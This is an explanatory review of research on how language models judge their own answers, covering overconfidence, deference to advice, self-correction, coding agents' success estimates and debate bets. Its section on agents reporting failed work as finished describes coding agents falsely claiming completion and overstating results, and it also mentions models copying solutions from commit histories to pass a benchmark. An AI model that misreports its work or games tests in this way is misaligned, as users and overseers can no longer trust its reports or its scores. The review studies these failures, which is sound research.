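| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy should have had no effect, because 50% was chance, and the prompt included a reminder of this. Above these thresholds, switching fell sharply, so a small difference in initial confidence could determine whether the model changed its answer.

The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The prompt gives some reason to doubt this, because it described the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset. The ideal values are therefore approximate, but that doesn't explain why advice no better than a coin toss would make the model change its answer.

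### Why one model can be both stubborn and too deferential

Users complain that chatbots cling to mistakes and also that they give in at the first objection. Both can happen because seeing its own answer raises a model's confidence in it, while an opposing opinion lowers that confidence too far. Whether the model keeps its answer depends on which effect is larger.

The same illustration can include both effects. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence by 0.21 and that, apart from this boost, Gemma still overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of 2.0. Confidence would therefore fall from 0.80 by about 0.34 and rise by 0.21, ending at 0.67, close to the correct value of 0.63. The model keeps its answer, and its confidence looks nearly rational because two large errors mostly cancel.

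The next table gives the average difference between each model's confidence in its first choice and the Bayesian ideal, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, answer hidden | 0 | −8 | −15 |
| No advice, answer shown | +21 | +14 | +14 |
| Opposing advice, answer hidden | −30 | −34 | −31 |
| Opposing advice, answer shown | +9 | +1 | −25 |

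Gemma 3 27B's error in the last row is only one point, so anyone who ran only that condition would conclude that the model has excellent judgement. For GPT-4o, the downward push was much stronger than the upward one. But its confidence was already 15 points too low in the baseline, so the advice doesn't account for all of the 25-point shortfall.

When GPT-4o could see its own answer, it changed 0.7% of its answers if it received no advice and 83.8% if an adviser disagreed. Someone who saw only one of these results would misjudge how readily it changes its answers.

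This also complicates the usual account of deference as *sycophancy*, a tendency to go along with whatever the user believes. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a sycophantic model should give too much weight to both agreement and disagreement, but theirs overreacted almost only to disagreement.

Newer models also differ in how easily they change their answers when challenged. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asked models to recommend a price for a product and varied how and when the prompt suggested a different one. According to the consultancy CRA, the models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and the study collected 350,000 recommendations. A single "Are you sure?" often led Claude to drop its own price for the suggested one, even an implausible one, while the OpenAI model revised more cautiously. The study has no counterpart to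 an adviser's stated accuracy, so it provides no way to judge how far the models should have moved.

### The same answer in the model's turn or the user's

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities, so their results don't show whether a model also states higher confidence when the answer is its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They used six open models, a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

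Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues first asked how much of the models' miscalibration comes from the chat format. To build a chat model, developers train a *base model* to predict text, then use *post-training* to teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Earlier studies had usually compared a base model without the chat format to a post-trained model with it, so they could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of post-training. Sanz-Guerrero's team also tested a post-trained model that received the question as plain text.

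On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, the base models had an average ECE of 0.06, calculated from token probabilities. Post-training raised it by 13.1 percentage points to 0.19, and adding the chat format raised it by another 2.7 points to 0.22. Post-training also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and the chat format by another 1.1.

The format matters more when the conversation already contains an answer. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn, either as the model's reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be right. They use *ownership bias* to mean higher confidence in an answer presented as the model's own than in the same answer presented as someone else's. They measured it with P(True), with a stated percentage, and with a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted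 to numbers. The table gives the extra confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
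| Average of the six | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The paper's figure of "up to 26%" is the average for the verbal scale. Individual models range from almost no bias to 46 points, and model size doesn't predict the bias. The larger Llama had hardly any bias in its stated confidence, while the larger Qwen had the most. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, had a clear bias on all three measures, but it was smaller than the open models' average on each.

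Moving an answer to the user's turn reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When they appeared as the user's, it was still between 135% and 243%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose this change as a remedy that takes little effort.

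The design limits what can be concluded from these numbers about ordinary use, because the prompts differed in more than the position of the answer. The percentage version, for instance, asked how confident the model was in "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. Some of the effect may come from that difference in wording, although the wording also indicates whose answer it is.

More importantly, the model had not chosen most of the answers. The researchers put each of the four options in its turn, so three quarters of "its" answers were wrong. In normal use, a model picks the answer in its turn, and these models picked the right option between 58% and 83% of the time on the same questions. Giving more weight to text in the model's own turn than to text from someone else is therefore a rule that usually works, but the experiment tested it where it fails. Kumaran and colleagues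 avoided this problem by showing the model's real answers and measuring any rise from its initial confidence.

Further tests without a list of options partly address the concern. The researchers repeated the comparison on two sets of open-ended factual questions and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems for which, according to the paper, the models generated their own answers. The average bias was smaller but still between 7.5 and 19.6 points, depending on the questions and the method.

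Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues see their result as evidence against sycophancy, since a sycophantic model should have trusted the user's answer more. This doesn't contradict the overreaction to opposing advice that Kumaran and colleagues found, because in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment the user's message contained an answer to assess, and nobody had challenged anything the model said.

### Errors that a model corrects only for someone else

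Confidence matters less if a model still fixes its mistakes when it sees them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models do this, and also compared answers in the model's turn with answers in the user's. In the simplest example, the answer given for 1 + 1 is 3. The model objected and gave the correct sum when that answer was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own turn, the model ended its turn there, though it could have continued with a correction.

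If a model can correct an error for a user, it has the knowledge to correct the same error in its own output. Tsui's measure, the *self-correction blind spot*, is the share of corrections that disappear when the error is the model's own:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

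For example, a model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's turn and 28% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The 14 open, non-reasoning models that Tsui tested averaged 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4%. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer in each of the test's three parts.

| | 14 models, user's error | 14 models, own error | Claude Sonnet 4, user's error | Claude Sonnet 4, own error |
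|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 99.7% | 42.7% |
| School maths with a planted mistake | 88% | 18% | 97.4% | 65.5% |
| Harder maths with genuine mistakes from model-written solutions | 62% | 20% | 87.7% | 57.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 corrected its own errors least often on the trivial questions, which it could clearly answer. Of the 14 models, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn on those questions, while two Qwen3 models corrected 0.4%.

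The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when a model loses few corrections. Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89% on the harder maths, but it corrected only 18% of those errors even when they were presented as the user's, so its correction rate fell by only 16 percentage points when they were its own. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot of 57% on trivial questions, but its correction rate fell by 57 points.

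The blind spot doesn't measure confidence either, since nobody asked the models how sure they were. A short answer such as "The answer is 3" is a natural place to stop, while a user's message always calls for a reply. Some corrections may therefore be missing only because the model stopped there, whatever it would have said if asked. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot. This fits both that explanation and his own view that the ability to correct the error is present but inactive. Reasoning models, which often write such words unprompted, had a small and sometimes negative blind spot.

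Moving an error from one turn to the other changes both its apparent author and its position in the conversation, and Tsui's design can't separate the two. He therefore limits his claim to the role of a text in the conversation and does not extend it to authorship.

The errors in these tests also came from the researcher or from existing datasets. To test real mistakes, Tsui collected errors that three small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, had made and left uncorrected in maths and factual answers. He then gave each model its own errors in the user's message. The models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors.

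Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught in its own work. But it may overstate the effect of attribution, because a model that answers a question again sometimes gets it right by luck. In the latitude experiment, Gemma changed about 12% of its answers when it answered a second time without seeing its first answer. Tsui's settings allowed much less randomness, so luck probably played a smaller part, but he didn't run the comparison that would measure it.

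These small models left at least 89% of real errors uncorrected even when the errors appeared to be someone else's. The models may not have known enough to correct them, in which case hiding the authorship would not help. The effect was much larger for planted errors, partly because the models could usually recognize those mistakes. Larger models might catch more of their own real errors this way, but Tsui did not test that.

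## Trials of self-review on reasoning problems and coding tasks

Every answer in Tsui's test was wrong, so changing an answer could not lower a model's score. In ordinary use many answers are right, and a model that reviews its work may replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Self-correction*, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside feedback, therefore improves accuracy only if the model corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

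### When a review improves accuracy

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly. It then reviews all its answers, fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and breaks a share *b* of the right ones. Its new accuracy is

$$a' = a + (1-a)f - ab$$

so the review helps only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose a model's initial accuracy (*a*) is 75%, and on review it fixes 20% of its wrong answers (*f*) and breaks 10% of its right ones (*b*). In every 100 answers, it fixes 5 and breaks 7.5, so its accuracy falls to 72.5%. Although it is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one, it starts with three times as many right answers as wrong ones. At 90% initial accuracy, *f* must be more than nine times *b* for review to improve accuracy.

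A model that ignored its first answer and tried again would exactly meet this threshold. If its chance of success on each question is the same both times, its average accuracy doesn't change, so *f*/*b* must equal *a*/(1−*a*). To raise accuracy, a review therefore has to do better than a fresh attempt. This requires some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which good calibration alone doesn't provide.

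### Self-correction in models from 2023 and 2024

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again, for up to two rounds. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but some of them had used the answer key to end the review as soon as the model gave the right answer. This sets *b* to zero, so accuracy can't fall.

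Huang and colleagues ran the self-review procedure with and without the answer key on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| | First answer | Two rounds, stopping on the right answer | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
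| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, maths | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, everyday knowledge | 64.0% | not tested | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Using an answer key to tell a model when it is wrong can raise its score without any reasoning, because the model can guess again. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so after a wrong answer the model can guess among the other four, and if that fails, among the remaining three. This would fix 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2 of the errors on average. It would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the answer key, and GPT-4 to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reached.

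Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on these questions fell by almost 38 points after one round of self-review. The model must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers, and more if it also fixed some errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant and that asking for a review pushes the model to pick another option.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, attribute much of the harm from self-review to the wording of the prompt. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. It switched to a tropical forest when told to "find problems" with this answer and improve it, but kept the field when asked only to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one.

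One study tested four models on six question sets, using neutral prompts and a temperature of zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable next token. Accuracy rose slightly for all four.

| | First answer | Review with Huang and colleagues' prompts | Review with neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
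| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

The wording of the review prompt probably matters more than the sampling temperature. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, and both lost accuracy when they reviewed their answers. In a comparison of prompts from the same study, GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 percentage points on maths after one round with the default request to report serious problems, but only half a point, or one question out of 200, when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain.

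Llama 2 lost accuracy even with neutral wording, though. Given the same request to verify and explain, its accuracy on everyday knowledge fell from 64% to 24% in one round. Where neutral prompts did help, the average gains in Liu and colleagues' results were only 0.6 to 1.1 points. For GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, the gain was 0.08 points, or one question in 1,221.

Liu and colleagues also report much larger gains for two models in the Qwen 2.5 family, including a rise from 73.7% to 85.4% for the 14-billion-parameter version. But that model's first answers to the school maths problems were 74.5% accurate, compared with 85.2% for the 3-billion-parameter version, which suggests that the larger model could have done better with a different first prompt. Huang and colleagues had found a similar problem in an earlier study, where the model had to write text that included a given list of concepts.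 Self-correction raised its score from 53.0 to 61.1. But when Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

A later test in materials science shows the effect of starting accuracy. In *MatSciBench* (2025), self-correction by five models without extended reasoning worsened 342 answers and improved 233, a net loss of 2.1 points. The loss was 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. The formula predicts this order if *f* and *b* stay about the same, because a model starts with more right answers to break on easy questions.

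### Checking during long reasoning

Reasoning models review their work without a separate prompt. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from models trained for long reasoning, compared with 3–15% for counterparts without that training. The two groups had about the same confidence calibration scores.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models change their answers when they check their own work. They used a language model to find every point in a written solution where the reasoning model reached a possible final answer, then compared each answer with the next. They studied eight open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, using 3,427 solutions per model to problems from five sets of competition and school maths.

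More than 90% of the self-checks confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure alone isn't evidence of overconfidence, because a good reviewer will confirm most first answers when most of them are right. The stronger evidence is that on the two hardest problem sets, models typically end up with between 30% and 80% of answers right, so the checking left many wrong answers in place. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, while models with a sound sense of their own uncertainty would do the reverse.

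Still, the net effect was positive for all eight models, unlike most results from 2023. Part of the reason may be that reasoning models can correct a slip before they reach any answer, while Kang and colleagues only count corrections made after the first answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this earlier kind of correction in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model plant an error in it, such as an overtime rate of 1.5 instead of the 1.2 stated in the problem, and let the first model continue.

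On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. The other reasoning model, QwQ 32B, fell from 95.2% to 66.4%. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no special training for long reasoning, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and three smaller models fell to about 10%. R1 is also by far the largest of these models, so its training may not explain all the difference. Silver and colleagues add that a model may notice planted errors more easily than its own, since it would have been unlikely to write them.

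This fits with the small or negative blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models. These models seem fairly good at catching an error that contradicts the problem, and much worse at overturning an answer they have already reached. A plausible reason is that checks after a first answer mostly repeat the earlier reasoning, as *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found. If that reasoning rests on a mistaken assumption, repeating it will produce the same answer and make it look confirmed.

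### Coding agents that estimate their own success

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task over many steps, reading and editing files and running commands. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents can predict their own success. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. On average, a task in the benchmark requires changing 107 lines across four files. An agent succeeds if its patch, the set of changes it makes, passes tests the agent hasn't seen.

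For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success at three stages:

- before the work, from the task description and the existing code
- during the work, from the record of steps taken when the first agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through
- after the work, from the finished patch

The second agent could read and search the code but not run it, so its last estimate is closer to a code reviewer's opinion than to that of a programmer who has just watched the tests pass. It also had not written the patch in the same conversation, so the tendency to stick with visible earlier answers that Kumaran and colleagues measured should have little influence here.

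The last row of the table gives the Brier score each model would have had after the work if it had always stated its overall success rate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate at 25% | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Mean estimate at 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Mean estimate at 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
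| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC at 75% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Brier score after the work | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score if the estimate always equalled the success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

After finishing the tasks, the models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Across all the methods in the study, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks gave a chance of success of at least 70%, while only 11% of those for solved tasks gave a chance below 30%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates but left all three models overconfident.

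Seeing the finished patch didn't noticeably improve the agents' judgments. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after it, but with so few successes, the differences are well within chance. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46 to 0.70).

Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying software, without being able to look it up. After seeing a tidy patch that supplied a name, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

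#### Falling confidence during the work

The models' confidence fell as the work went on, in 71% of tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% with Claude Opus 4.5. It fell about equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, and Claude's estimates dropped slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Falling confidence would therefore be little help to a company that wanted to save money by stopping failing tasks early.

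Gemini 3 Pro is a possible exception. Its AUROC was 0.49 a quarter of the way through, rose to 0.64 at the halfway mark and stayed there, although this is based on only 22 solved tasks.

Claude's average confidence also shows that a single calibration figure can mean little here. It fell from 64% before the work to 17% near the end, then rose to 61% for the finished patch, while the success rate was 27% throughout. The average must have matched the success rate at some point between the halfway mark and the last checkpoint, but Claude's AUROC at both was 0.52, barely better than chance. The wording of the prompts may account for some of the swing, because the one used during the work asked about signs of confusion and the one used afterwards asked for a review of a proposed patch.

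#### Whether models favor their own patches

Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether reviewers simply favored patches from their own model. They had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review each other's patches as well as their own on 25 tasks.

| Reviewer | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. This may be because GPT's patches were better, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks, rather than because GPT favored its own work. Averaged across the two reviewers, the preference for one's own patches was only (23 − 19)/2 = 2 points.

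This comparison can't rule out the kind of bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found by changing only the apparent author of an answer, because Kaddour and colleagues compared different patches. But it makes favoritism an unlikely explanation for the main result. GPT gave Gemini's patches an average 51% chance of success, though Gemini had solved only 22% of the full set of tasks.

### How much faulty tasks could explain

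All these gaps depend on the benchmark's tests correctly identifying which patches work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit published in July 2026, found that the tests are often wrong. An automated process, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks (27.4%) as broken. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

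Some tests check for details that the task description never mentions, so they reject working patches. Like other grading mistakes, this inflates the measured overconfidence.

Suppose that 30 of Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks were broken and that the agents were marked as failing all 30. If every one of those solutions was actually correct, GPT-5.2-Codex's true success rate would be 35% + 30% = 65%. This is an extreme upper bound, since it assumes the agent solved every broken task but only half of the sound ones. A more moderate assumption is that it solved the broken tasks as often as the sound ones, which would make its true rate 35/70 = 50%.

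| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| If agents solved broken tasks as often as sound ones | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| If every broken task hid a correct solution | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |

Under the moderate assumption, the models are still overconfident by 22 to 46 points. At the extreme bound, the gap shrinks to 8 points for GPT and 4 for Claude, and Claude's would disappear if the engineers' higher count of broken tasks is right. Gemini would remain overconfident by 25 points.

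Even the moderate assumption is probably too generous, because agents do pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports a best pass rate of 80.3% on the public tasks, so if 30% of tasks are broken, at least a third of those must have been passed. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the automated process did so in 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. False passes like these make the true success rate lower than the recorded one, and so make the overconfidence larger.

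Faulty tests would also make a model look worse at telling good patches from bad ones, because they count some good patches as failures. If those good patches got the same estimates as the recorded successes, the AUROC of 0.58 for GPT's estimates after the work would really be about 0.60 on the moderate assumption and 0.65 at the extreme. Neither score would help much in choosing which patches to check.

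*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), a later study of different tasks, reports that models' confidence better distinguished success from failure. On AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, the confidence that four models stated after the work had an average AUROC of 0.72. So the near-chance values in Kaddour and colleagues' study shouldn't be taken as typical of all agents.

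### Agents that report failed work as finished

Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers couldn't run the code, but agents usually can. *FeatureArc* (2026) suggests that running tests does very little to limit an agent's overconfidence when the agent wrote the tests itself. Its agents added features to a project in stages, and the researchers graded each stage with hidden tests. When they compared attempts at the same stage, 52.9% passed the hidden tests if the agent's own final tests had passed, and 47.9% passed if those had failed.

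An agent that misunderstands a requirement is likely to write tests that contain the same misunderstanding. In 45% of the stages where an agent's tests covered every listed criterion, its code still failed the hidden tests. Agents also did not notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), another test in which agents build on their own earlier code, examined agents' final reports. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, the agent listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. The rate of unqualified reports of completion ranged from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7, and was 38% for Claude Fable 5.1.

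Agents gave the same kind of report in 73% of the steps that passed. If half of all steps fail, a report of completion therefore lowers the chance of failure only from 50% to 42%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.52}{0.5 \times 0.52 + 0.5 \times 0.73} \approx 0.42$$

Treating these reports as a two-valued confidence score gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.73 − 0.52)/2 ≈ 0.61, close to what Kaddour and colleagues found for numerical estimates.

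Models' admissions of failure are more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build other agents, none of the 21 final reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the record. All nine unsupported reports were claims of success. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

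#### Evidence from real use

Logs of real work show the same behavior, though its frequency is harder to measure there. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions from public repositories for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early.

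That percentage is a share of complaints, not the chance that a given report is false. It leaves out false claims that developers didn't notice or fixed in the code without complaining. The share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of complaints fell, so false reports may not have become more frequent. The rise wasn't statistically significant within either code editors or the command line, the two settings the researchers compared.

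In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of command-line sessions, rather than relying on complaints. According to Tang and colleagues, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses for which the model was recorded. One researcher compared each report with the log of the agent's actions, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.2%.

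This is the best available estimate from real use, but it covers more than failed work reported as finished. A report counts among the 162 if it gives a wrong file count or makes a claim that goes beyond what the log supports, even if the claim is true. Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of claim in a separate set of 339 that agents had withdrawn after a user's challenge, and found that 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

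Many of these overstatements followed real work and checks. One agent merged a set of changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. The agent found this out only after the user said that the pull request still showed conflicts.

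## Debates in which each model bets on winning

When two models debate from assigned sides, the opponent's objections in every round give each model reason to doubt that it is winning. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether these objections lower a model's confidence. After each speech, the model bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. On average, the bets started too high and rose as the debate went on.

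### Four versions of the debate

The ten models date from early 2025 or before: Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's chat model and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B. They debated six policy motions. One model had to argue for the motion and the other against it, and each gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. With every bet, a model also wrote its reasoning, which the opponent couldn't see.

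Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In one, the opponents were different models. In the other three, a model debated a copy of itself. One of these three had no further change, one included a statement in the prompt that the model's chance of winning was exactly 50%, and one made the bets visible to the opponent. The last column of the table is the closing bet minus 50.

| | Opening bet | Closing bet | Rise | Overconfidence at the close |
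|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 10.4 | 33.3 |
| Identical models | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 | 25.2 |
| Identical models, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Identical models, public bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 | 24.2 |

By the end, both sides put their chances of winning above 50% in all 60 debates between different models, and in 87.5% of all 240 debates. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides put their chances at 75% or more.

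A model debating its own copy has no reason to think itself the better debater, as it might against a different model. Yet identical models' opening bets were 14 percentage points too high. Telling them that they had a 50% chance of winning removed this initial error, but their bets then rose by 7 points during the debate. A debate can't make both copies more likely to win, so this rise is the study's most direct evidence that debating itself increases overconfidence.

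The study can't settle whether an audience affects the bets, because the paper is inconsistent about what the models in the public condition were told. The main text says that a 50% chance of winning was only implied, but the printed prompt states that the chance is exactly 50%. If the main text is right, the public bets should be compared with the private bets of identical models. Those were almost the same, which would suggest that the models weren't bluffing to discourage their opponents. If the printed prompt is the one the models received, the proper comparison is with the third row, and public betting raised the opening bet by 13.5 points and the closing bet by 17. The opening bets give some reason to trust the main text, since models that certainly received the statement opened at 50.0.

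### Measuring overconfidence without knowing who won

The last column of the table applies the zero-sum check, which doesn't depend on any verdict. Let *x* be the probability of winning that one side states and *z* the probability that the other side states. Let *y* be 1 if the first side wins and 0 if it loses, so the second side's outcome is 1 − *y*. The average overconfidence of the pair is

$$\frac{(x-y) + \bigl(z-(1-y)\bigr)}{2} = \frac{x+z-1}{2}$$

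The outcome cancels. Averaged over many debates, the right-hand side is simply the mean bet minus 50%.

If each side's final bet in a debate is 83%, close to the average for different models, the two sides are overconfident by an average of 33 points whichever side wins. The winner's bet is 17 points too low and the loser's is 83 points too high, and the average of −17 and +83 is 33. The pair's Brier score is (0.17² + 0.83²)/2 = 0.36, whereas two debaters who each said 50% would have scored 0.25.

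One debate like this doesn't prove that either side reasoned badly, because two honest forecasters with different information can both expect to win. Suppose each side's speech is strong half the time and weak half the time, a strong speech beats a weak one, and a coin flip decides the debate when the speeches are equally good. Each side knows only how good its own speech is. A side with a strong speech has a 50% chance of facing a weak one and winning, and a 50% chance of facing another strong one and winning half the time. It should therefore estimate its chance of winning at 75%. A side with a weak speech should estimate 25%.

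In a quarter of these debates, both speeches are strong, and both sides' honest estimates of their chance of winning are 75%. In another quarter, both speeches are weak and both estimates are 25%. The average estimate over all the debates is 50%, as it must be for honest forecasters whatever information they have, because exactly half of all debaters win. The evidence of overconfidence is therefore the average estimate over 60 debates, since a single pair of high bets shows little.

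The 61.7% figure is also too high for honest forecasters, although this takes another step to show. Let *q* be the share of debates in which both sides claim 75% or more, and *r* the share in which only one side does. These debates contain 2*q* + *r* such claims. At most *q* + *r* of them can come true, since only one side wins each debate. If the claims are calibrated, at least 75% of them must come true:

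$$q + r \ge 0.75\,(2q + r), \quad\text{so}\quad r \ge 2q$$

For every debate in which both sides are that confident, there must be at least two in which only one is. Since *q* and *r* can't add up to more than 1, *q* can't exceed one third. For the models, *q* was 61.7%, almost twice that limit.

The average combines both debaters' bets, so it can't show which one was overconfident when they are different models. Debates between copies of one model do measure that model's overconfidence, because it wins exactly half the time and its mean bet should be 50. The figures also come from only ten models and six motions, so the 120 closing bets in each condition are far from independent, and the exact averages could change with different motions.

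### Whether a bet is a probability

The calculation assumes that a bet of 73 means the model thinks it has a 73% chance of winning. But Prasad and Nguyen framed the bets as dollar amounts, and the stakes didn't reward a model for betting its actual estimate. How much a person should bet depends on the payoff and their attitude to risk, as well as their chance of winning.

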